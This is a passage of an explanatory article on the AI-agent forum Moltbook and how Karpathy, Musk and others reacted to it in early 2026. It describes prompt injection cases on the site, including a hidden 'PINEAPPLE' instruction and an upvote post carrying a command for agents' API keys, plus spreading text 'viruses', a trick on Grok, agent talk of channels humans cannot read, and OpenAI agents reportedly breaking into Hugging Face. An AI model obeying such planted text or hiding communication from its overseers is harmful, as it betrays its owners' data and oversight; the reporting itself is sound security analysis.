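# How prominent AI figures reacted to Moltbook in January and February 2026

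## What Moltbook was and what happened in its first week

Moltbook is an internet forum in the style of Reddit where AI agents write the posts and comments and people may only read. The technology entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Within three days, social media was full of its posts, in which agents wondered whether they were conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion and called for the end of humanity. Some of the best-known people in AI commented, and they disagreed widely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, admired the site and then warned people against using the software behind it. Elon Musk saw it as an early stage of the singularity. Others thought it was overhyped, faked or dangerous. How well these judgements hold up depends mainly on who could write under an agent's name and what the site's counters measured.

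An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions with tools, such as reading and sending e-mail or posting online, rather than only answer questions. Most accounts on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free open-source agent software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. The software was called Clawdbot until 27 January, when Steinberger dropped the name after a complaint from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. For the next three days it was called Moltbot, which gave Moltbook its name. Huamani (2026) explained for the Associated Press, in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, and can open and manage the owner's files.

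Two other terms, "takeoff" and "singularity", recur in the reactions, though there is no agreed test for either. A takeoff is a period in which AI abilities grow so fast that people struggle to follow or steer them. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes hard to predict or control.

### How an agent joined and posted

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, published two days after the launch, the British software developer Simon Willison (2026) described how an agent joined the site. The owner sent the agent a one-line message with a link to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's site that contains written instructions mixed with commands. The agent read the file, saved it and three companion files on the owner's computer, and registered an account through Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs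 use the site. Each account had an API key, in effect a long password sent with every request. The agent then sent its owner a claim link, and the owner posted a tweet to prove ownership.

After that the owner did not need to do anything. OpenClaw has a timer, the "heartbeat", that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a list of tasks. Moltbook's instructions added a task to download a fresh file from moltbook.com and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last visit. (Schlicht has given a shorter interval, about 30 minutes.) On each visit the agent could read the feed, and its language model produced a post, a comment, a vote or nothing. Willison spotted the weakness straight away. Every agent that had joined this way had instructions to follow whatever the owner of moltbook.com, or a hacker who broke into the site, put in that file.

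### Where a person could step in

The homepage carried the line "Humans welcome to observe", but owners could do a good deal more than observe.

Owners could shape the agent beforehand. A text file, SOUL.md, defines an OpenClaw agent's character, and the owner can write or edit it. Other files cover the agent's schedule and memory. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs concluded that the human creator determines what an agent believes, how it talks and which topics it takes up, though some owners give it more latitude than others. If an owner describes the agent as a mystic with doubts about humanity, it will write posts that fit that description on schedule, with no further effort from the owner.

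They could also tell the agent to post. The German broadcaster DW reported that the blogger Scott Alexander expected these prompts to range from "post about whatever you want" to a set topic. Moltbook's own files also included the suggestion "share something you helped your human with today". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, attributes the agents' habit of writing about "my human" to that kind of prompt.

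People could also post without using a language model at all. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, shows that a person with an API key could send the site an ordinary web request containing any text, which would then appear as an agent's post. Moltbook had no way to check whether a model or a person had written it. This weakens an argument that DW attributes to Alexander, that so many comments appeared so quickly that no posts could be people's verbatim words. People couldn't have typed them that fast, but they could have used a script to post them. On 31 January, according to 10a Labs, an account named Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in a single minute in a campaign with the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". The most likely explanation is that one person used a short program.

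A human-directed post, meaning one that a person wrote, dictated or prompted for, therefore looked like any other post on the site.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the web pages it reads as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. On most websites, this works only if an agent happens to visit, but Moltbook's intended readers were all agents, many with access to people's files and passwords. This is why *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) treated planted posts as more serious than the doubts about authenticity.

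*Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives a harmless example. An anonymous account published a post titled "AI Agent Security Research". Its code contained an instruction, invisible to a person viewing the page, to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and the agent's username. Any agent that did so showed that it followed instructions from strangers. 10a Labs found a less innocent post, headed "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", which included a ready-made command for the reading agent to run using its own API key.

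### The first two weeks

On 31 January, the technology news site 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of the agents on Moltbook and post as them. All the early viral themes had appeared before that report.

| Date (2026) | Events |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Schlicht opens Moltbook. The first post about consciousness that Li could find appears at 19:25 UTC. |
| 29 January | One account starts promoting cryptocurrency. Another announces the "Church of Molt", the beginning of the mock religion Crustafarianism. |
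| 30 January | The first anti-human manifesto appears at 01:01 UTC. Screenshots of the site are spreading by now. Willison records 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on the homepage counter. Steinberger renames Moltbot OpenClaw. |
| 31 January | Traffic reaches nearly 43,000 posts a day. Hackerclaw floods the site. 404 Media publishes its report. Wiz, which has found the same hole, contacts Moltbook at 21:48 UTC. |
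| 1 February | Moltbook closes the last of the holes that Wiz has found at 01:00 UTC. The site goes offline for about 44 hours. |
| 2 February | Wiz publishes its findings. |
| 3 February | Moltbook returns with every API key reset, so owners have to reconnect their agents. |
| Early February | Moltbook introduces a check meant to keep humans out. |
| 5 February | The site's counter passes 1.6 million agents. Four accounts post about 118,000 comments in one day. |
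| 10 February | Li's fourteen-day record ends, at 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments. |

Two of these dates are uncertain. Li dates the start of the outage to 31 January in one passage and 1 February in another; a 44-hour gap ending on 3 February fits the later date. 10a Labs dates the check on humans only to "early February", after the Hackerclaw flood. The check was a reverse CAPTCHA, a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in scrambled text with a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. It made posting by hand harder, but it couldn't prove who had written a post, because a person could give the puzzle to a language model to solve.

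### The exposed database

An AI system wrote all of Moltbook's code from Schlicht's description, a practice that programmers call vibe coding. The site kept its data with Supabase, a database service, and the key to that database was in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Supabase intends the key to be public, and it does no harm as long as the customer has switched on a setting that limits which records a visitor can reach, but Moltbook had not done so.

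The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the gap, and 404 Media based its report on his discovery. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) reports that 404 Media confirmed the gap by altering O'Reilly's Moltbook account, with permission. O'Reilly had warned Schlicht, then heard nothing for a day. Two lines of database code would have fixed the problem.

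Wiz found the vulnerability separately, within minutes of starting to look. Its researchers could read 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. After Moltbook blocked access to the sensitive records, Wiz found that it could still edit any post on the site, and changed one to prove it. Moltbook blocked such edits at 00:44 UTC on 1 February.

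Neither Wiz nor Tech Newsday reports that an outsider misused the flaw, and owners had easier ways to fake posts by their own agents. But the flaw makes the name on a post from those first days weak evidence of where the text came from, and that includes the posts in the screenshots that made Moltbook famous.

### What the account counts measured

In the first week, the press reported 1.5 million AI agents, a figure that referred to registered accounts. Registering an account took one API request, and the site did not limit how many requests a person could send, so a simple loop could create hundreds of thousands of accounts. This helps explain how the count rose from 32,912 on 30 January to 1.5 million a few days later.

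In the same database Wiz found about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each, though almost no owner had close to that number. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, told the Associated Press about directing a single agent to register a million accounts (Huamani). Neowin mentions a researcher whose agent registered 500,000, perhaps an earlier stage of the same exercise. If Nagli's million was part of the 1.5 million, one person held two thirds of the total and the other accounts average about 29 per owner. An unknown number of other owners may also have registered accounts in automated loops, so even 29 may not be typical.

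The figure of 17,000 owners also doesn't show that humans wrote the posts. Wiz's summary of the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots" describes who owned the bots. A bot may have posted on its own heartbeat for days, or its owner may have dictated every word, and the owner table can't distinguish between the two cases.

Activity is a better guide than registration to how many agents took part. Li counted 55,932 agents that posted or commented in the first fourteen days, under 4% of the advertised 1.5 million. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a larger dataset of more than 4 million posts. Both counts are large for an experiment with AI agents talking to each other, but far below 1.5 million.

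### What became of the site

Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Steinberger was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents", Fortune (2026) reported. On 10 March Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Moltbook's team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's newer AI division. Meta did not disclose the price.

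Moltbook was still online under Meta's ownership in late 2026, but most of its growth had come early. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, a paper from February 2026, includes a homepage screenshot that already shows more than 2.8 million registered agents. On 6 June the counter stood at 2,895,874. By then the homepage also listed 206,839 "human-verified" agents, about 7% of the total.

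## Karpathy's enthusiasm and the warning that followed within a day

Andrej Karpathy was on OpenAI's founding team, later directed AI at Tesla, and had about 1.9 million followers on X when Moltbook opened. Many programmers had learned how language models work from his videos and writing, so they were likely to read his praise as a technical judgement.

### Two posts on one Friday

On 30 January Karpathy wrote on X that events on Moltbook were "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". He added that people's agents were "self-organizing on a Reddit-like site for AIs" and discussing "even how to speak privately". He was quoting another user's tweet, which included screenshots of a Moltbook post about private communication.

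Karpathy's term "takeoff-adjacent" is a fairly weak claim, because it likens the site to science fiction about a takeoff without saying that one has begun. "Self-organizing" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the agents, rather than their owners, were deciding what to do. The only example he gave was the agents' discussion of private communication.

The second, much longer post came the same day. Ma (2026), in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*, dates it to "late Friday". Fortune published that article at 12:51 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday, so the date is unlikely to be wrong. Late Friday in the United States was already Saturday 31 January in Europe, so readers there may have seen the two posts under different dates.

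Two details suggest that Karpathy's two posts were hours apart. In the long second post, he joked that everyone had heard too much about the site "today already". That post also gave the number of agents as 150,000, while a reply to his first post mentioned 33,000, close to the 32,912 that Willison recorded that Friday. Later coverage often omitted this timing. In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, a report for The Verge, Field (2026) wrote only that the second post came "after some backlash", without specifying the interval.

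### What he conceded

Karpathy opened the long post by saying that people were accusing him of overhyping the site, and offered to add something "beyond just memes in jest". He evidently wanted readers to take the first post as partly a joke.

He then conceded most of the critics' points. He said Moltbook's activity had "a lot of garbage", including spam, scams, crypto promotion and prompt injection attacks. Much of it, he wrote, was "explicitly prompted and fake posts/comments designed to convert attention into ad revenue sharing". X pays some users a share of its advertising income, so a person could stage an alarming Moltbook post, put a screenshot of it on X and earn money from the views.

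He also acknowledged that people had put language models in a loop to talk to each other before. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes one such experiment from 2023, Smallville, in which Stanford and Google researchers had 25 agents play the inhabitants of a small town.

Karpathy concluded that the site was "a dumpster fire" and said he definitely did not recommend that people run "this stuff" on their computers. Doing so put their computers and private data at high risk. He had run his own agent in an isolated computing environment, "and even then I was scared".

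An isolated environment is a machine, real or simulated, that has no access to the owner's ordinary files and accounts. Ma's article explains the precaution with Willison's argument that an agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. An agent on Moltbook necessarily does the last two. Isolation cuts off its access to private data, so an attacker who plants an instruction can steal much less.

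The precaution also removes most of the reason to own such an agent. OpenClaw appealed to people because it could handle their mail and calendars, which it can't do without access to them. Karpathy could accept that limit because he was experimenting. Owners who wanted a working assistant had to choose between safety and usefulness, so for them his advice came close to a recommendation not to use OpenClaw.

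### What he kept

In the rest of the post, Karpathy defended his interest in the site, mainly by pointing to its scale. He wrote that "we have never seen this many LLM agents" (agents built on large language models) connected through a "global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad", meaning Moltbook itself, where agents leave text for other agents to read later. Each agent was "fairly individually quite capable", he wrote, with its own data, tools and instructions, and a network of them at this size was "simply unprecedented".

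Karpathy's figure of 150,000 came from the site's unreliable counter of registered accounts, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even with a tenth as many agents, Moltbook would still differ from the simulated communities researchers had built before. Experimenters wrote the characters in those communities, while thousands of different owners had set up the agents on Moltbook, and many of those agents could act on real accounts and files.

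He then returned to a distinction he had drawn a few days earlier to explain most arguments about AI. Some people judge a technology by what it does now, the "current point", while others judge it by how fast it is improving, the "current slope". He agreed with the critics about the current point but thought they were overlooking the slope, as agents were becoming more capable and more numerous at once, in networks that might reach millions.

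This is a reasonable distinction, but it makes the optimist's case hard to test, because anyone can dismiss a disappointing result as the "current point." Moltbook was two days old, too new to show much of a slope, so the evidence for rapid improvement had to come from the general progress of language models. Someone who doubted that putting more agents in contact with each other would produce anything new had no reason to change their mind because of Moltbook.

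Karpathy was careful about the most dramatic outcome. He did not "really know that we are getting a coordinated 'skynet'", the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, although he thought the site resembled "the toddler version" of many takeoff stories. What he was sure of was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale". He also listed things that might follow:

- **"Viruses of text that spread across agents."** A planted post could instruct each agent that reads it to post it again. Ma reports a warning that the security company Palo Alto Networks had published the day before Karpathy's posts, which makes this more plausible. OpenClaw agents keep a memory between sessions, so an attacker can plant harmless-looking fragments that an agent stores and only later assembles into an instruction.
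- **"Gain of function on jailbreaks."** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The phrase "gain of function" comes from virology, and the worry is that jailbreaks would grow more powerful as they passed between agents.
- **"Weird attractor states."** These are subjects or moods that conversations between models keep sliding into. Platformer notes that Claude, the model behind many Moltbook agents, already had a documented tendency to drift into talk of consciousness when conversing with copies of itself.
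- **"Highly correlated botnet-like activity."** A botnet is a set of hijacked computers that obey one operator. Agents that run on the same few models and fetch the same instruction file could behave alike even without an operator.
- **Delusions or psychosis, "both agent and human".** Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, was also worried about the human half of this. Judging by the messages that strangers were sending him, he wrote, "AI psychosis is a thing".

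He introduced the list with "we may also see" and gave no dates or thresholds, so it is more a set of things to watch for than a testable forecast.

The second post looked like a reversal on whether to install the software. Someone who had read only the first post might well have installed it that evening, but not after reading the second. Karpathy's admission that many Moltbook posts were prompted or fake also undercuts "self-organizing", the strongest claim in his first post.

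But he had not recommended the software, so the warning contradicted nothing he had written. He repeated the comparison with takeoff fiction and ended by conceding only that perhaps he was overhyping "what you see today", but not "large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle". Field's statement that he "walked back some of his initial claims" is about right, though it was only some. He gave way on the quality of the evidence but kept the view he had used it to support. In the long post, he mentions fake posts in general but does not return to the one he had shared a few hours earlier.

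### The post in the screenshots

Karpathy quoted a tweet by an X user called Valens, who reported that an AI on Moltbook wanted encrypted private spaces where "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read what agents told each other, and ended the tweet with "it's over".

Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026), a post on an economics blog, reprints the Moltbook text at length. The text begins with a complaint that every conversation on the site is public and that agents "perform for an audience". About half of it is an advertisement for ClaudeConnect, a tool the agent says it has been using and describes as open source, encrypted and "built for agents". The agent says "this isn't a pitch" but encourages readers to check out the tool.

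The words that frightened people, "not even the humans," are in that half. In the reprinted text, they are part of the sentence that explains what ClaudeConnect does. Valens's tweet presented this product description as something an AI wanted, and without the product's name it reads like the start of a conspiracy.

The account behind the post was eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the site, whose owner used the name CalCo on X. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander reported that the agent's owner had created its preferred messaging app, and found this reassuring. He thought the episode showed "excessive AI loyalty" more than rebellion, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". The text on Marginal Revolution does not mention that the owner made the app.

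Eudaemon_0, or whoever was writing under that name, then replied to Karpathy in public, "I'm the agent who wrote that post", and denied that the encryption was meant to keep humans out. The writer said that CalCo, the agent's human, could read every post, tweet and encrypted message, and that ClaudeConnect only protected the two of them from third parties. The writer also said the agent had reached the top of Moltbook's leaderboard "by working with my human every step of the way".

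That is hard to reconcile with "not even the humans". The second version is more consistent with how the technology works. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so the company running the server in between can't read it. But an OpenClaw agent's device is normally its owner's computer, where the owner can open the agent's files. The original post was advertising the product and exaggerated its secrecy. If the owner was involved at every step, the post is also poor evidence of agents organizing themselves.

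### Stewart's check

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction risk from AI, was among the first to investigate the screenshots. Stewart checked the three most viral ones in which agents discussed private communication. Two were linked to agents whose owners were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that, according to Stewart, did not exist. The number X assigned to Stewart's post encodes a posting time of 02:26 UTC on 31 January, which was still Friday evening in the United States, the same evening as Karpathy's long post.

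An owner had to tweet to claim an agent, so anyone could go from the agent to the owner's X account and see what else the owner was promoting. Those promotions are good evidence of a motive, but they don't show who wrote the agent's posts. Stewart was suitably cautious about this, later telling Field that humans had either written the posts or at least directed them. Stewart also said that AI scheming was a real concern, but that Moltbook was "not a very clean experiment" for observing it, because owners can steer their agents with prompts.

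The sample was also small and unusual. All three posts were about private messaging, which makers of private messaging apps have reason to post about, so finding that two were promotions tells us little about agents' posts on memory or religion. Stewart's opening line, that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", claimed more than the check showed. Moltbook was also difficult to search, which makes the missing post slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

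Other writers nonetheless relied heavily on the check. Kahn (2026) described it for Fortune's readers in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, and Li cites it. Reports that seem to confirm each other often draw on this one thread.

### Fake, human-written or promotional

MIT Technology Review overstated Stewart's finding. Its article on Moltbook as "AI theater" originally stated that the post Karpathy shared "was fake" and "written by a human pretending to be a bot". It appears to have based this on Stewart's thread, which it linked to but which had not established the claim. The magazine later amended the wording. By then, Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) had copied the original sentence and credited it to a "detailed investigation" by the magazine. Platformer had also written, without qualification, that the screenshots Karpathy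 quoted "turned out to be fake", although the same article says that posts about private communication "appear to have been promoting commercial services".

An advertisement can be perfectly genuine, and "fake" covers at least three different situations here.

Stewart concluded that one of the three screenshots was faked, meaning nobody had ever published the post it showed, but did not conclude this about the one Karpathy shared. Marginal Revolution reprinted the text of the post Karpathy shared, Alexander discussed eudaemon_0's campaign for encrypted messaging, and the agent's account claimed the post as its own. Accounts can also be fake. O'Reilly, the researcher who found the exposed database, told Field about getting a verified Moltbook account under Grok's name by tricking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, into tweeting a verification phrase. Nothing similar has come to light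 about eudaemon_0, whose owner talked openly about the agent.

A human may have written the post, since CalCo could have typed or dictated it and Moltbook had no way to detect that. Nobody has produced direct evidence, though, and the promotional style is weak evidence because models write that way as readily as people do.

The evidence indicates that an agent's account published the post and that the agent's owner had a product to promote. CalCo may not have dictated the post. A standing instruction to tell other agents about ClaudeConnect would probably have been enough, and the model could have added the reflections on performing for an audience. Even without an instruction, an agent whose files contained a lot about its owner's messaging project might have mentioned it. Probably only CalCo knows which of these happened.

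Whether the owner wrote the text or only shaped it matters less for Karpathy's first post than the argument about fakery suggests. His example was meant to show agents organizing themselves, and it fails in either case. It showed only that a person had already built a private channel for agents and was looking for users.

Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* reported that Peter Girnus, a security researcher, claimed on X to have written the manifesto in 20 minutes, but his claim is very probably satire.

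Girnus regularly posts invented stories in the first person. Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, examined one from March about losing a fortune on eleven properties in the metaverse, and found others in which Girnus posed as an executive at OpenAI or at the Canadian coffee chain Tim Hortons. In April Girnus posed as a producer of the White House correspondents' dinner and accused journalists of taking 147 bottles of wine. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that when the incoming president of the correspondents' association objected, Girnus replied that the story was "satirical fiction" with an invented narrator, "a format I write in regularly".

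Neither fact check covers Moltbook, and a habit of writing fiction doesn't prove that this story was fiction. But Girnus's claim also fits badly with the other evidence. The post promotes a tool that belonged to eudaemon_0's owner, and eudaemon_0's account publicly took credit for it. Girnus would have had to ghostwrite an advertisement for someone else's app. Complex qualified its coverage with "if what Girnus claims is true".

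### Karpathy's own agent

Karpathy had his own agent on Moltbook, which he ran in isolation. While trying to get Schlicht's attention about the exposed database, O'Reilly publicly warned Karpathy by name that the leaked keys would let anyone post as any agent, "including yours". O'Reilly asked readers to imagine crypto scams, inflammatory political statements or invented opinions on AI safety that appeared to come from someone with Karpathy's following.

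His precautions could not have prevented this. Isolating an agent protects its owner's files, but a copy of the key to the agent's account leaked from Moltbook's database. An impostor could have used it without accessing Karpathy's computer or tricking his agent with a planted instruction. There is no report that anyone used the key.

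## Musk's singularity remark and how short quotations spread

The press quoted two remarks about Moltbook by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI. Together they come to 24 words.

Late on Friday 30 January, Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, reacted to Moltbook by posting "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah." The next day Musk responded to a post by Karpathy with "Just the very early stages of the singularity", adding that people currently use "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". Fortune quoted both remarks on Monday 2 February in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026).

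### Which Karpathy post Musk was answering

Ma did not specify which of Karpathy's posts Musk was answering, but it was very probably the long, cautionary one. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* identifies it as that post, though it describes the post as explaining "why this is all good rather than terrible", an odd summary of a text that calls the site a dumpster fire. The timing fits, since Karpathy wrote the long post late on Friday. In it, he compared Moltbook to the "early stages of a lot of AI takeoff scifi", and Musk's "very early stages" looks like an echo of that phrase, which is not in the quoted parts of the first post.

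If Musk had been replying to Karpathy's enthusiastic first post, his remark would have escalated the claim from something that resembles a takeoff to the singularity itself. As a reply to the long post, it is closer to "of course it's a mess, this is only the beginning". Musk would then be agreeing with Karpathy that the site's direction matters more than its present state. He did not address the post's concessions or its security warning.

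### What the remark asserts

Musk's line about the Sun is true, but it has nothing to do with Moltbook. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion, which is about 20,000 times less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Even the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about half a billionth of the total. Musk was probably alluding to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they control and counts all of human history so far as very early.

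Musk's claim about the singularity is harder to assess because he did not define the word. Ma contrasted the usual meaning, AI surpassing humans, with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and artificial intelligence to merge by 2045. A forum for AI agents might be a small step towards AI surpassing humans, but it has little bearing on whether the two merge.

The remark is also hard to disprove, because "very early stages" has no end date and would be compatible with even a slow decade. Musk had been more specific at the World Economic Forum in Davos earlier that month. According to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), he told the BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink that AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than 2027. That prediction has a deadline, though people could disagree about how to measure it.

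Musk's "Just the very early stages" is an observation, and if anything he seems to welcome the singularity more than fear it. He named no danger and asked nobody to do anything. Ma nevertheless called the remark a "much more ominous take" than Willison's, and journalists had some reason to hear it that way, because Musk has often spoken of AI as a threat to humanity. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* also presented an earlier Musk post, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", as a warning, then described him promoting the achievements of Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

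### The singularity again, in July and November

Musk's later uses of the word support that reading. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark in the days after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, wondered why this was news, since Musk had made the same claim in January, the year before, and as far back as 2017.

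On 22 November Musk used the phrase "Welcome to the Singularity" twice, once about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in version 15 of Tesla's driving software and once in a reply to the science communicator Liv Boeree, where he also wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." The evidence for the wording is thin but consistent. srmanuel (2026) copied both remarks from the news site Ticker in *Welcome to the Singularity*, a post on the forum Free Republic. Mark's (2026) blog post *Elon Musk* has the same words for the reply to Boeree.

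Within ten months, Musk went from saying the singularity was in its "very early stages" to saying it had arrived. He greeted superintelligence with the same phrase he had used for a car update. By then he had much more to point to. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he cited a string of AI achievements in mathematics and computer science, though the experts interviewed for the article were not convinced. The same article lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who think the early stages have begun, which is close to what Musk wrote in January.

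In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Marcus suggests some tests. He points out that employers who replaced staff with AI have quietly rehired people, that the promised age of abundance has not come, and that people can still switch the systems off. These are reasonable objections to Musk's November claim, but they don't count against his January one, because someone who thinks the singularity has barely started would expect all three.

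### From X to the newsrooms

The screenshots and both of Karpathy's posts came on Friday 30 January. On Saturday, two news outlets each used only one of his posts, and so reported only half of his opinion. Axios' *No humans needed* quoted the first post. It included a "reality check" that described the agents as "human-built and human-directed", but ended with Lee and Musk's exchange, under the label "The bottom line". Ma, in the earlier of two Fortune articles, used the long post, which warned about security, and did not mention Musk.

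Musk's second remark was in headlines by Sunday. iPhone in Canada's *Elon Musk Warns Viral AI-Only Social Network Moltbook is ‘the Singularity’* (2026) also said that Karpathy "echoed this sentiment", though Musk was responding to Karpathy. On Monday Fortune published Ma's article about Musk at 10:52 a.m. and Roytburg's about leaders "begging people not to use Moltbook" at 1:27 p.m. On Tuesday the front page of the British newspaper Metro read "Dawn of the AI chat-plot", while Kahn, also in Fortune, criticised "breathless headlines about the coming robot rebellion". Huamani's Associated Press report, which Fortune carried on Friday 6 February, paired Musk's remark with Karpathy's first post and a few words of his second.

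Axios called Lee a co-founder of "BitGro", a misspelling of BitGo, and repeated the error in its newsletter. Entrepreneur's *‘We Are the New Gods’* has the same misspelling next to the same exchange with Musk, so Entrepreneur very likely took the exchange from Axios, directly or through another article, rather than from X.

### What the shorter versions left out

*What Is Moltbook?* (2026), an explainer from the Indian news site LatestLY, dropped one word from Karpathy's phrase, which turned a comparison into an announcement. The table shows this and other examples beside the original wording.

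| Version in the press | Words behind it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Musk "warns" that Moltbook is "the Singularity" (iPhone in Canada, headline) | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | The headline omits "just the very early stages" and adds a warning. |
| The launch "ushered in" the early singularity (Huamani) | The same remark | Musk did not claim that Moltbook had started anything. |
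| Moltbook "has alarmed tech leaders" (Entrepreneur) | "Yeah." | One word of agreement becomes alarm. |
| "Incredible sci-fi takeoff" (LatestLY) | "Incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" | "Adjacent" is missing. |
| Karpathy "later backtracked" (Huamani) | "It's a dumpster fire" | The same post calls the network "simply unprecedented". |
| AI leaders are "begging people not to use Moltbook" (Roytburg, headline) | "I also definitely do not recommend that people run this stuff" | A warning about agent software becomes a warning about the forum. |

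Short quotations mostly leave out the words that limited the original claim. Headline writers need short phrases, and "very early stages" and "adjacent" are easy to cut because the sentence still works without them. The articles below the headlines were often more careful. iPhone in Canada, for instance, quoted "very early stages" a few paragraphs down.

The last row matters most in practice. Roytburg's headline also contains the phrase "disaster waiting to happen", which comes from the title of Marcus's essay about OpenClaw. Marcus compared the software to "a weaponized aerosol" and worried about people giving it their passwords. The headline has some basis, because joining Moltbook increases the risk of prompt injection. But an owner who stayed off Moltbook while running OpenClaw with full access to a work computer could have read the headline and felt safe, and both Karpathy and Marcus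 would have disagreed.

"Backtracked" has a similar problem, since Karpathy's second post kept the main argument of the first. In *Moltbook*, an essay for The Common Reader, Cooperman (2026) writes that Karpathy first thought the platform "incredible" and then took "a closer look", which suggests that he investigated and changed his mind, but he was replying to critics.

### The debunking got shorter too

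Stewart checked three viral screenshots and said that one showed a post that didn't exist. Brown (2026) named Stewart in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, an article for Reason, and wrote that this post "may have never existed". A day later, Kahn wrote in Fortune that the post "didn't actually exist" and attributed the finding to "one researcher". Kahn's version had neither Brown's hedge nor Stewart's name, so Fortune's readers could not easily tell that it referred to the same check.

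Some X users stated the conclusion much more broadly. The Daily Dot reproduced a post by the account KookCapitalLLC claiming that "everything on moltbook is fake". As evidence, the post offered screenshots in which the account's owner told a bot to publish a plan to overthrow humanity, and the bot did. The screenshots show that an owner can dictate a post, but not how many other owners had done so. Another user, 0xCygaar, guaranteed that most of the top posts were "just humans pretending to be AI". The Daily Dot rightly called that claim unverifiable.

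Professional journalists made a version of the same mistake. Roytburg wrote that Wiz had found the "vast majority" of the agents "were not autonomous at all", but Wiz had counted the agents' owners and had not measured how independently the agents acted. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which criticises exaggerated claims about AI, said that "Everything about Moltbook is hype" and contrasted this with Karpathy's first post. That post was easier to criticise than his second, in which he had conceded much of the newsletter's case.

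### The token and Andreessen's follow

Some of the people spreading the excitement had money at stake. MOLT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency token that people trade because of a joke or trend), appeared at about the same time as Moltbook. It had no official connection to the site, and NDTV found no evidence of a financial link.

Axios reported on 31 January that the MOLT token had risen more than 1,800% in 24 hours, a rally "amplified" when Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI and crypto. ChainCatcher's *Data*, a market report written about 20 minutes after the follow, shows that the token's total value jumped from about $8.5 million to a peak of $25 million after the follow, then stood at $23.85 million. A 1,800% rise to that level implies a value of about $1.3 million a day earlier,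 so MOLT grew nearly sevenfold before the follow and not quite threefold afterwards. Traders evidently treated the follow as an opinion on Moltbook, although Andreessen had not expressed one by following the account.

*A Reddit-like social network for AI agents is getting weird* (Ashraf, 2026), a CoinDesk story from Friday night, put the token's rise at more than 7,000%. The two percentages probably describe the same rally at different moments. A 7,000% rise from $1.3 million gives roughly $90 million, and The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* puts the peak at $93 million, with over $100 million traded in the first day. Musk's remark can't have started the boom, because Ashraf's story reported it the night before he made the remark on Saturday. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that the token had lost 75% of its value by Monday, which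 would put it back near its level just after Andreessen's follow.

### What counts of the conversation can show

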